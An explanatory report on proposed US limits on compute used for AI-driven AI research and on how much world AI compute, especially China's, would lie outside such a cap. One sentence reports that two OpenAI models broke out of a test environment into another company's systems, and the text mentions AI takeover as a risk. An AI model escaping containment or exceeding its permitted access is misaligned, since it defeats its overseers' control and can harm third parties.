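# How much of the world's AI compute would lie outside a US-led cap on inference for AI research

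## What a cap on inference for AI research would limit

An inference cap is a limit on the computing power that AI companies may use to run AI systems on AI research. Researchers and policy groups proposed several measures of roughly this kind in 2026, as AI systems did more of the work of building their successors. They fear a loop, usually called recursive self-improvement, in which better AI systems do better research, which yields still better systems, until progress is too fast for anyone to check. A cap would slow this loop by limiting the computing power available for it. But a cap binds only the countries and companies that accept it, so its effect depends partly on how much computing power others have.

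### Compute, training and inference

AI compute is the processing capacity of chips built for training and running AI models. Because capacity varies across makes and generations of chips, analysts measure it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same capacity. (Nvidia is the leading designer of AI chips, and it released the H100 in 2022.) A newer chip that does the same work two and a half times as fast counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents. The conversion is rough, because a chip that does arithmetic faster than another may move data in and out of memory more slowly.

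The chips are used for training and inference. Training adjusts the very large set of numbers that makes up a model until the model performs well. Inference is running the trained model to produce output. The numbers stay fixed during inference, and each answer to a customer adds a little to the total computing used.

Training and inference overlap in practice. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model attempts many tasks and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Making the attempts is inference. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, count them as "internal inference", along with safety evaluations and the coding agents that a company's own staff use. Anyone drafting an inference cap has to decide whether it covers this part of training.

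### How inference becomes research labour

Once a model can do a researcher's work, a laboratory can add researchers by running more copies of the model instead of hiring people. If each copy takes *c* H100-equivalents to run, and the laboratory sets aside *C* of them, then *C*/*c* copies can work at the same time, day and night. Doubling the number of chips doubles the labour, and so does a software improvement that halves *c*. As software improves, a fixed amount of inference compute therefore supports more research each year.

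Larsen and Dean list compute for experiments and compute for training runs as inputs alongside labour. Automated AI research therefore needs compute both to run the AI researchers and to test their ideas. An inference cap in the strict sense limits only the first use. A laboratory under such a cap could move the freed chips into bigger experiments or longer training runs and have its human staff direct them. Whether that would be a good substitute depends on whether ideas or the compute to test them would run short first.

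In 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reviewed the evidence on how far AI research has been automated. The length of software tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human would need, was doubling about every seven months. On one open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar five to seven days. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research will be fully automated by 2028. IFP found less evidence that partial automation was already speeding up progress in general. On Anthropic's benchmarks, its Mythos models were on a steeper trend than their predecessors, but independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no speed-up as of August 2026.

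### All inference, or inference for research

The proposals below aim to limit the inference used for AI research. A cap on all inference would ration chatbots, coding assistants and other services that run on a model, but these proposals would not, and some would push companies to serve more customers. Someone would therefore have to distinguish research inference from other inference.

One way to decide which inference the cap covers is by user, so that it covers inference inside the company and exempts inference for outside customers. An auditor can check this without reading what the model was doing, but the rule would also exempt a start-up that buys a model's services and uses them for AI research. The other way is by the type of work. Larsen and Dean would have companies log every job with its user, chip type and time window, and in some cases the transcript. AI classifiers and human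 reviewers would then sort the jobs by whether they help to make models more capable. Larsen and Dean concede that capabilities work is hard to define precisely, so they define it broadly and include work that advances both capabilities and safety.

### The AI Futures Project's options

The most specific proposals come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Larsen and Dean belong to. *How to pace the US frontier*, which the group published in August 2026 and called tentative, sets out four options.

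The first is a stopgap that would temporarily halt improvements to frontier models, the most capable ones. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to reserve 100% of their compute for outside customers and leave idle whatever they could not sell. The group sees two weaknesses in this. Companies might generate training data in advance and store it, and human engineers would keep making models cheaper to run.

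Instead of a halt, the second option would require companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on inference for outside customers and at least 25% on published safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities research. Auditors with extensive access to the companies would check the allocation. To prevent companies from using customer inference to advance their own capabilities research, the companies would agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from anyone else.

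The publication rule exists because safety research and capabilities research are hard to distinguish, especially for a regulator who knows less than the company does. The rule means the auditor doesn't have to distinguish them, because a company that did capabilities work in the safety share would pay for all of it and then give the results to its competitors. A drawback is that companies may keep their best methods out of the safety work to avoid revealing them, which may make the work less relevant to real systems. The group would start the safety share at about 5%, allow some redactions, and raise the share once the arrangement had been shown to work. Its modelling assumes that the safety share still produces capabilities progress worth another 5% of compute, so the effective allowance is closer to 10%.

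In Larsen and Dean's example of what a company's disclosure might look like, capabilities research takes 64% of compute and customers take 19%. Reducing the research share to 5% would be a cut of about 92%. Because the limit applies to a share of compute, a company whose stock of chips grew thirteenfold could return to its old level of capabilities research while obeying the rule. The group lists absolute limits among the possible designs, but its main proposal uses percentages, which it expects the government to adjust as it measures capabilities.

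The 5% has to cover training and experiments as well as running AI researchers, and the company decides how to divide it, so this is not strictly an inference cap either. The same is true of the newer plan that Larsen and Dean published in November, which would cap capabilities research directly. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", the period of very rapid AI self-improvement, by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to prepare something more durable, such as the international agreements sketched by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and in the AI Futures Project's own scenario *AI 2040*.

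The third option limits the quality of the AI models that do research, not the number of copies. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some months earlier (the group's best guess is nine), but they could run as many copies as their chips allowed. In the group's modelling, progress is faster than under the minimums at low capability levels and slower at high ones, where the group thinks extra time is worth most. The public would also normally get a model before the company could use it for AI research. The rule restricts companies most if self-improvement turns out to be fast, so people who doubt that it will be fast have less reason to object. Its weakness is enforcement, since auditors would have to judge which of a model's activities count as AI research. The group recommends choosing either this option or the minimums, not both.

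Anthropic's chief executive has proposed a milder rule than the nine-month one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before applying a new frontier model to their own AI research, to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated 60-day and 14-day waits using the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. The 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and the 14-day wait by 37. The delays are small because research continues in the meantime with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

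The AI Futures Project's fourth option would limit risk directly instead of using proxies. Independent assessors would estimate the risk from each company's operations, and the government would set a ceiling, for example a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. Compute would matter only as one source of risk among others. The group considers this the ideal regime but also the easiest to implement badly, because it depends entirely on the assessors' judgement.

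### What the "Pacing the Frontier" letter asked for

The AI Futures Project drew up its options in about a week, in response to an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published the letter on 28 July 2026, and the number of signatories later passed 1,300. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter came shortly after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

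The signatories asked Washington to back work with other countries on the technical and institutional means to "deliberately pace the frontier" of AI research done by AI. They did not ask any company to slow down at that moment or say what pacing would consist of, and they named no cap on inference or percentage of compute. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party to hold every company to the same rules, rather than a pause.

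The frontier lab employees went to the government because each company, and each country, is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, according to a passage of their letter that the blogger thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. That pressure matters for any cap. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said his company had helped shape the letter's wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

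It is easier to gather support for a term than for a specific rule. Nearly four months after the letter, Leicht (2026) wrote of the term in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, "No one knows what that means." The Institute for Progress had also found it vague and offered a conditional definition. The government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, incentives would encourage it to move compute and staff from those activities either to spreading existing AI more widely, through inference for customers and new applications, or to research that makes further automation safer.

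Under this definition, pacing may never start, and if it does, AI could still improve much faster than it does today. This is very different from a standing 5% allowance. Both designs would direct compute to customers and safety, but they differ on whether to act before anyone has shown that the danger exists. None of the think tank's 23 near-term recommendations is a cap. Most concern transparency, government expertise and the technology for verifying what data centres are doing.

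### The law as of December 2026

No country currently caps inference for AI research. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares state laws in California, New York and Illinois, which cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a voluntary policy that the company can drop.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress from two Democrats and one Republican, is the closest thing to a legal basis for the cap. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, limit companies' "rate of growth in capabilities" or the inputs they use to develop frontier models. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call it the first bill to directly address the pace of AI development, and they read it as allowing the center to ban fully automated AI research. Compute is an input, so the center could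 presumably cap inference under the same clause, though the draft contains no figure.

The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt dangerous models almost at once, but most of the act's other measures would also take 18 months to come into effect. If Congress passed the act in January 2027, they would start in July 2028. OpenAI's and Anthropic's leaders expect AI research to be fully automated by that year. Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would also let the government block dangerous models. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, which would go well beyond a cap.

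### Who would be covered

All these measures would start with American companies. The AI Futures Project accepts that China might not follow, but argues that a domestic rule would still slow Chinese developers, who learn a good deal by copying American models and methods. It also warns that an international agreement would have to address "dark compute", meaning unmonitored chips outside the agreement. It wants governments to start limiting the number of these chips now.

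In this report, a coalition is the group of countries that adopt and enforce the same cap, and a holdout is a country that has AI compute but stays out. The outside share is the percentage of world AI compute that the coalition's cap does not reach. It would be much smaller for a coalition that includes China than for the United States alone. The outside share also depends on whether the cap applies based on where the data centre is, who owns the chips, or whose work is running on them. These can involve different countries. For example, an American company may own a data centre in the Gulf, and a Chinese company may rent chips in Malaysia.

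## How a country's share of AI compute is measured

Published estimates of China's share of the world's computing power run from about 5% to 22%, and estimates of the US share from 46% to about 75%. The estimates differ mostly because researchers count different things. Some count AI chips, while others count all data-centre servers. Some assign the hardware to the country where it is located, and others to the owner's country. The unit may be arithmetic speed, electrical power or the number of chips.

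| Measure | Unit | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips by country of arrival, since 2022 | Processing capacity | 72% | about 10% |
| AI chips by country of arrival, since 2022 | Number of chips | | about 18% |
| Known AI clusters, May 2025 | Processing capacity | about 75% | 15% |
| AI chips by owner, end of 2025 | Processing capacity | at least 71% | just over 5% |
| AI chips by owner, end of 2025 | Gigawatts | | about 11% |
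| All data centres by region | Gigawatts | about 50% | about 22% |
| All computing capacity | Processing capacity | 46% | 21% |
| All data centres | Number of sites | 45% | |

### The world total and its growth

The main public source for the world's stock of AI chips is Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*. It uses financial reports, company disclosures and other evidence to estimate how many chips the five largest designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) have sold. It converts each chip to H100-equivalents by its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, which is the number of operations on 8-bit numbers it can do per second under ideal conditions. The database omits smaller designers, including Chinese ones such as Cambricon, so it slightly underestimates the total and probably underestimates China's part by a larger proportion. The records start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for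 the rest. Leaving out earlier sales changes the total very little, because older chips are a tiny part of a stock that grows this fast.

The world's stock of AI compute was roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put it above 15 million, and its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put it at around 20 million. The second figure dates from May 2026 but probably describes chips sold up to the end of 2025, the last quarter in Epoch's ownership data. Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 25% of the world's total, which also implies a total of about 20 million.

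The stock has grown a great deal since then. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You, Epoch AI) finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mention some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July. There was no such lull for Google's TPU chips, which Broadcom produces. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, equal to 40% of all the AI computing power Google owned at the end of 2025.

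Estimates for 2026 are less certain. Compute capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in the most recent year that Epoch AI measured. Starting from 20 million H100-equivalents, that rate gives about 32 million in the middle of 2026 and 52 million at the end. A second estimate is higher. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang 2026) reports that the 60-odd largest AI sites represented about 12 million H100-equivalents in July, some 27% of the compute deployed worldwide, which implies a world total of 44 million. Some of those sites were still under construction, so the 12 million may include chips that were not yet running, in which case 44 million is too high. An estimate of 50 million for the end of 2026 is therefore reasonable but could easily be off by a third.

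If the stock grows 2.5 times in a year, 60% of it is less than a year old (1 − 1/2.5). A national share can therefore change quickly, and an estimate from early 2025 covers only a small part of the current stock. A 1% share equaled about 200,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and, at that growth rate, would equal about 500,000 a year later.

### Where the chips arrive

In October 2026 Epoch AI introduced a method that traces AI chips across borders by combining customs records with estimates of what countries produce for themselves. Nearly all advanced AI chips go to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor and its memory into one finished part, so almost all of them pass through customs when they leave. According to the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, this makes the tracing possible. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses this method to estimate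 that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The remaining 18% or so is spread across all other countries.

The US share of newly added AI chip capacity is higher than its 72% share of the total stock. 何 reports that 78% of the capacity added in the first half of 2026 went to the United States. If the stock grows 2.5 times a year, half a year's additions make up about 37% of it, so the US share of the stock before 2026 must have been between 68% and 69%. The US share has therefore been rising. Epoch had earlier estimated that the United States held about 75% of frontier AI capacity at the end of 2025, but it used a different method, so the difference between 75% and 72% is not evidence that the US share fell.

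China's share also depends on whether one counts chips or measures their processing capacity. China has about 18% of the world's chips but 10% of the processing capacity, so the average chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere (0.56 against 1.10 times the world average). This is because of export controls and China's reliance on weaker chip models.

Customs records can be wrong because people make false declarations. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Epoch's Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Relying on the Malaysian records would place more than $3 billion of hardware in the wrong country. Using several kinds of evidence, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers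 brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. That range is 1.5% to 8% of a world stock of 20 million. If the customs-based method missed all of these chips, China's true share would be higher by that many percentage points. The method presumably catches some of them, since Epoch's staff know about the problem, but a figure of "about 10%" for China has an error of at least a few points.

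Customs records also don't show who uses a chip after it arrives. If a Chinese company rents computing capacity in Malaysia, that capacity counts toward Malaysia's share. Epoch AI notes in its work on smuggling that such rentals are generally legal under current US export controls.

### Lists of known clusters

Before the customs method, the usual source was a list of clusters, which are groups of AI chips that work together at one site. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) introduced the best known of these lists. Its compilers recorded each cluster's country, owner, chip type, number of chips and power capacity where they could find them, rated how certain each entry was, and flagged possible duplicates. Adding up the entries by country gave the United States about 75% of the total and China about 15% in May 2025. Epoch AI found that the shares of Germany, Japan and France, which have long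 had large scientific supercomputers, were marginal.

The list covered only 10–20% of the world's AI capacity, and Epoch has since discontinued it. Low coverage distorts countries' shares only if the compilers found a larger fraction of clusters in some countries than in others, and they probably did. American companies announce their clusters to investors and customers, whereas Chinese owners have had reason not to disclose theirs since the export controls began. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used the data to compare countries, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because of the limited coverage and what it calls the "broader opacity" of data on China's computing.

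A made-up case shows how much this could matter. Suppose the compilers had found 20% of American capacity, 10% of Chinese capacity and 15% of everyone else's. Dividing each share of the list by its coverage gives 375 units for the United States (75/0.20), 150 for China (15/0.10) and 67 for the rest (10/0.15). The true shares would then be 63%, 25% and 11%, and overall coverage would be 17%, well within the stated range. The customs-based estimate makes so large a Chinese share unlikely, but the list alone isn't enough to rule it out.

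The cluster paper also measured performance in 16-bit operations, while Epoch's H100-equivalents now use 8-bit ones. An H100 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit. Older chips that run no faster at 8-bit therefore count for half as much in an 8-bit comparison as in a 16-bit one, which lowers the share of any country with many of them.

Epoch's newer list of data centres, which Liang reports on, covers only the largest sites. Three of the roughly 60 sites are in China. This count is a poor guide to national totals because three-quarters of the world's compute is at sites not on the list.

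### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI also sorts the world's stock of AI compute by owner, using company disclosures and outside analysts' estimates. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies held just over 5%. The remaining 24% or so belonged to everyone else, including smaller American cloud companies and AI developers, so 71% is a minimum for American ownership.

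This 71% and the 72% from customs records cover different sets of chips and are close by coincidence, so the 71% doesn't confirm the 72%. Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, is in Tennessee and belongs to SpaceX, so it counts towards the 72% but not the 71%. A hyperscaler's data centre in Ireland or Japan counts only towards the 71%.

China's two figures differ by a factor of two, and smuggling probably explains much of the gap. Ownership estimates rely on disclosures, and no company discloses that it bought smuggled chips, so the 5% figure is better read as the share Chinese companies are publicly known to own. That share is 1 million H100-equivalents out of a world stock of 20 million. Adding Epoch's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would bring China to about 8%. Epoch also describes those 660,000 as roughly a third of China's total compute, which implies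 a total of about 2 million, or 10% of the world stock.

Owning a chip is also different from using it. Epoch AI points out that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use to train and run their models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from cloud companies, so a table of chip owners attributes the compute used for their research to Microsoft, Amazon or Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* instead estimates the total compute used for research, training and inference by five developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. All five belong to American companies, so these estimates cannot be used to compare countries. Epoch AI also found that frontier developers used less than half of the world's AI compute in the spring of 2026. A cap that applied only to them would have left more than half of it uncovered, much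 of it in the United States.

### Electrical power

Analysts often describe data centres in gigawatts because power is easier to observe from outside than chips. A developer may announce a site's power capacity without disclosing which chips it contains. When Epoch AI estimates how much compute each developer uses, it starts from power disclosures where it can.

Power is a misleading measure for comparing countries, though. China has roughly 5% of the world's AI compute measured in H100-equivalents but about 11% measured in gigawatts, because its chips use more power per operation. Chinese owners therefore use 11/5, or 2.2 times, the world's average power per H100-equivalent, and everyone else uses 89/95, or 0.94 times. Dividing the first by the second shows that a Chinese company needs about 2.3 times as much electricity as one elsewhere for the same peak performance.

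Epoch AI estimated that the 15 million H100-equivalents it counted would draw over 10 GW, excluding server and building overheads. That is about twice New York City's average consumption. The average is around 0.67 kW per H100-equivalent, but at the ratios above, Chinese owners would need about 1.5 kW and other owners a little over 0.6 kW.

Gigawatts are a good measure of how much AI hardware a country could run if it had better chips. China's electricity supply would matter a lot if the export controls ended or Huawei's chips caught up. But China's 11% share of gigawatts overstates its current share of compute by a factor of about two.

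### All data centres and all computing

Some widely quoted figures measure data-centre capacity or total computing capacity rather than AI chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis publishes data-centre capacity by region in gigawatts. Dividing the American and Chinese figures by the world total gives about 50% for the United States and 22% for China. A Chinese academician gives similar numbers, 46% and 21%, for all computing capacity, which includes the ordinary servers used by websites, banks and government offices.

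These figures agree because both describe the general digital economy, in which China is large. The United States leads China by a little more than two to one in both. Its lead in AI compute is about seven to one by the customs-based measure and at least thirteen to one by ownership.

China has about 22% of the world's data-centre power, 11% of the power that AI chips draw, and 5% of AI processing capacity. The second figure is half the first because a gigawatt of Chinese data centre contains half the world's average amount of AI hardware, measured by power. The third is lower still because that hardware is less efficient. The comparison is rough, since the 22% refers to data centres in China and the other two figures to Chinese owners, who also have chips abroad. But differences in what is measured, rather than errors, explain most of the gap between the highest and lowest estimates of China's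 share.

Counting data centres is an even cruder measure, because it ignores their size and whether they hold AI chips. Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds* cites the insurer Allianz Trade's count of 5,427 operational data centres in the United States, 45% of the global total. Most of these have few or no AI chips. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia and SpaceX's Colossus 2 would each count as one site, although Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

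### Existing and announced capacity

Companies and governments announce data centres years before they finish them, and some never get built. National totals that include announced capacity can therefore be far too high, especially for small countries with one very large project.

A ranking by the chart publisher Voronoi (2025) most likely includes planned sites in its H100-equivalents but not in its chip counts. It lists the United States with 39.6 million H100-equivalents, "nearly half" of the world's total, followed by the United Arab Emirates with more than 23 million and Saudi Arabia with over 7 million. These three countries add up to about 70 million, but the whole world had only about 20 million at the end of 2025. The ranking also lists only about 188,000 chips for the Emirates, so each chip would have to equal more than 120 H100s. The TPUs that Broadcom shipped in 2026 equal about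 2.5 H100s each.

Announcements can change a country's share this much because the planned sites are so big. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW of power. One such site would use nearly as much power as all the AI chips Epoch had counted up to the end of 2025. The Federal Reserve handles this by charting existing and planned clusters separately, and it leaves China out of the chart of planned clusters because too little is known about Chinese plans. Adding the two charts together would therefore include other countries' planned growth until 2030 but none of China's.

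A smaller version of the problem affects chips that companies have already bought. Epoch AI cautions that delivered chips may take time to come online. If the stock grew 2.5 times a year and installation took three months everywhere, about a fifth of the stock would not be running yet. This delay would change countries' shares only if some countries install chips more slowly than others or are waiting for power.

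### Why peak operations misstate inference capacity

H100-equivalents are calculated from peak arithmetic speed, which is a better measure for training than for inference. A language model writes its output one token (a word or part of one) at a time. For each step, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory, which takes longer than doing the arithmetic on them, so its arithmetic units are idle much of the time. Serving many users in the same step helps because the chip reads the weights once for all of them, but it also needs memory for each user's conversation.

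Nvidia's H200 shows this effect. It has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory. Its peak speed is identical, so it counts as exactly one H100-equivalent. Yet according to Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, it produces up to 1.9 times as much output when running Llama 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. Wing is an investment firm and "up to" implies a favourable case, but it is hard to dispute that memory caused the gain, since nothing else changed.

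Memory capacity also matters. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 810 GB, and overheads bring the total to about 1,053 GB. A standard machine with eight H100s has 640 GB, so the operator must either store the parameters less precisely or split the model between machines. Eight H200s can hold the whole model. Chips running a model together must continually exchange intermediate results, so slow connections leave fast processors idle.

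*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) describes Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as operations per second. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) combines the index with chip sales. It finds that the world's capacity for agentic inference, the kind that AI agents need for long tasks with many steps, grew 4.6 times in a year, while compute capacity measured by peak 8-bit operations grew 2.6 times. The average H100-equivalent therefore became almost 1.8 times as good at running agents. An automated AI researcher is an agent of this kind, so a forecast based on peak operations would have underestimated the growth in research labour by nearly half.

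The effect on national shares is less clear. The improvement came with the newest chips, and most of those went to the United States. If an H100-equivalent outside the United States supported only half as much agentic inference as one inside, the American share would rise from 72% to 84% (72 divided by 72 + 14). But counting in H100-equivalents understates how useful some chips in China are for inference. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, cutting its arithmetic speed to satisfy export controls but giving it slightly faster memory than the H100. It counts as only about 0.15 H100-equivalents but is far more useful than that for inference. If the average H100-equivalent in China were twice as good at inference as one elsewhere, China's share would rise from 10% to 18%. China's actual share depends on the mix of chips in each country and could be above or below 10%.

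### Which measure fits an inference cap

A cap on inference for AI research would ideally be based on how many AI researchers a country's chips could run at once. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI systems, measures something close to this for individual machines. Its test replays the recorded work of real coding agents to find how many agents a system can run at once while still answering each one quickly enough, and gives the result in agents per megawatt. Turning this measure or Epoch's index into national shares would require an inventory of each country's chips by model, including smuggled ones. Until such an inventory exists, H100-equivalents are the best available unit for comparing countries, though China's inference share could be well above or below its share of peak operations.

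The customs-based measure is the best starting point among those in that unit. It covers chips that exist, is meant to include all of them rather than a sample, and sorts them by location. Location matters because a cap would do little without inspections, and a government can most easily inspect buildings on its own territory. The measures of all data centres include too much equipment that could never run an AI researcher, and would make China's share look more than twice as large as it is. The old cluster list is out of date.

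Ownership is the better measure if a law also applies to companies' data centres abroad. The United States could require Microsoft or Google to obey a cap in their foreign data centres, and the cap would then cover more than the 72% of compute located in the United States. It is hard to say how much more, because the two sets of estimates give totals by owner and by country, but not how much compute each owner has in each country. Ownership data also show that a regulator could cover 71% of the world's AI compute by auditing five companies.

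Neither measure deals properly with rented chips. A Chinese developer that rents chips in Malaysia from an American company would be outside a cap based on American territory or one that applies only to American developers, but inside a cap based on American ownership. Drafters would have to decide how the cap treats such cases before anyone could calculate the exact share of compute outside it.

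Timing makes a smaller difference. No cap will start before 2027, and by then about 60% of the world's AI compute will be chips installed after the start of 2026. If the United States keeps taking 78% of new capacity and the world total keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the US share will rise from 72% to about 76% within a year (0.4 × 72 + 0.6 × 78).

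## China's AI compute

If China did not adopt the cap, it would have more AI compute outside it than any other country. It had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about a tenth of the world's AI compute, and it probably has about 3 million now. Chinese companies rent roughly another million in other countries. They have the electricity and buildings to run far more, but they can't get enough chips. In November 2026, the US government tightened its rules on the chips they rent.

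### Where the chips came from

Some of China's AI chips are foreign chips that companies bought legally, some are Chinese designs, and the rest were imported in violation of US export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents for this last group, about a third of China's roughly 2 million. Its other figures imply about 1.2 million from legal purchases and domestic production, which would make the total 1.86 million.

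The 1.2 million can be split further, though only roughly. Chinese companies spent almost $18 billion on Nvidia's H20, a weakened chip made for the Chinese market, before the US government restricted it in April 2025. Those purchases are equivalent to about 220,000 H100s.

Most of the rest came from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) cites estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 600,000 of the older 910B by the end of March 2026. A 910C equals about 0.76 H100s. The 910B has about half as much processing silicon, so 0.38 is a fair guess for it. Together they come to about 920,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei sold some of these in early 2026, so the total at the end of 2025 was probably nearer 800,000.

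| Source | H100-equivalents through 2025 | Share of China's total |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | about 800,000 | 43% |
| Chips brought in against US export controls | 660,000 | 35% |
| Nvidia H20, bought legally | 220,000 | 12% |
| Other legal purchases and other Chinese designers | about 180,000 | 10% |

The last row is 1.86 million minus the other rows. It has to include every Nvidia chip that Chinese companies bought before the controls tightened in 2023, plus the output of Cambricon and other small designers. It looks too low for that, so one of the other rows may be too high or the total too low.

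Foreign factories made the main parts of most of the AI compute in China, including much of what Huawei sold. Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* describes a teardown of Huawei's 910C chip that found processors from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that also makes Nvidia's chips, and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei was using up stocks of these parts that it can't easily replace.

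### The official count

The Chinese government's figure for the country's AI compute at the end of 2025 is 1.59 million petaflops. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. The government does not state the precision of those operations, meaning the number of bits used to store each number. An H100 does about two petaflops at 8-bit precision and one at 16-bit, so China would have about 800,000 H100-equivalents if the figure assumes 8-bit precision and 1.6 million if it assumes 16-bit.

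The government has used 32-bit precision before. Hanso (2025), in *More than Meets the AI*, reports an official target of 300,000 petaflops for 2025 in that unit. But an H100 does only about 0.067 petaflops of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so on that reading China would have had 24 million H100-equivalents, more than the whole world had. The 16-bit reading is the most plausible. It falls between Epoch's 1.2 million without smuggled chips and 1.86 million with them, as one would expect if official statistics cover some of the smuggled chips and miss others. (Selling them is legal inside China, so owners have less reason to hide them from Beijing than from Washington.)

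More recent official figures are higher. ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026) gives 2.185 million petaflops at the end of June 2026, 177% more than a year earlier, and over 2.45 million at the end of July. The July figure comes from a different agency, so the one-month increase may not be real.

The 177% growth rate implies that the official total was about 0.79 million petaflops in June 2025 and doubled in the following six months. At 16-bit precision, that is an increase of 800,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei made only about 800,000 chips in all of 2025, each worth at most 0.76 H100s, so smuggled chips and other designers would have had to supply the rest. It seems more likely that the government started counting some data centres it had previously missed.

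The growth since December is easier to believe. Applying it to Epoch's figure of 1.86 million H100-equivalents gives about 2.6 million in June 2026 and 2.9 million in July. The estimate of about 3 million for the end of the year is based on these figures and Huawei's expected output for 2026, so it could be off by half a million or more in either direction.

### Horinger, Zhengzhou and other large sites

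The best-documented large AI site in China is Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to identify the cooling units on each roof, then estimated how much heat the units could remove and, from that, how much power the servers inside could draw. One group of buildings had so few cooling towers that it probably holds no powerful AI chips. Four others had dense cooling, enough for 286 MW of computing equipment. The researchers could tell that a building was in use because its fans looked blurred and coloured in the images, which showed that they were turning.

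From Huawei's chip sales about four months before each building opened, they then estimated that the three operating buildings hold 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. That is equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the cost so far at $6.4 billion and projects that the fourth building will raise capacity to 104,000 H100-equivalents in December.

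Of the other Chinese sites that the researchers examined closely, only VNET's at Bayin Ulanqab and Huawei's at Wuhu are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Horinger has 81,000 H100-equivalents. If that is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, that American site alone has about 1.15 million (81,000/0.07), more than half of China's total at the end of 2025.

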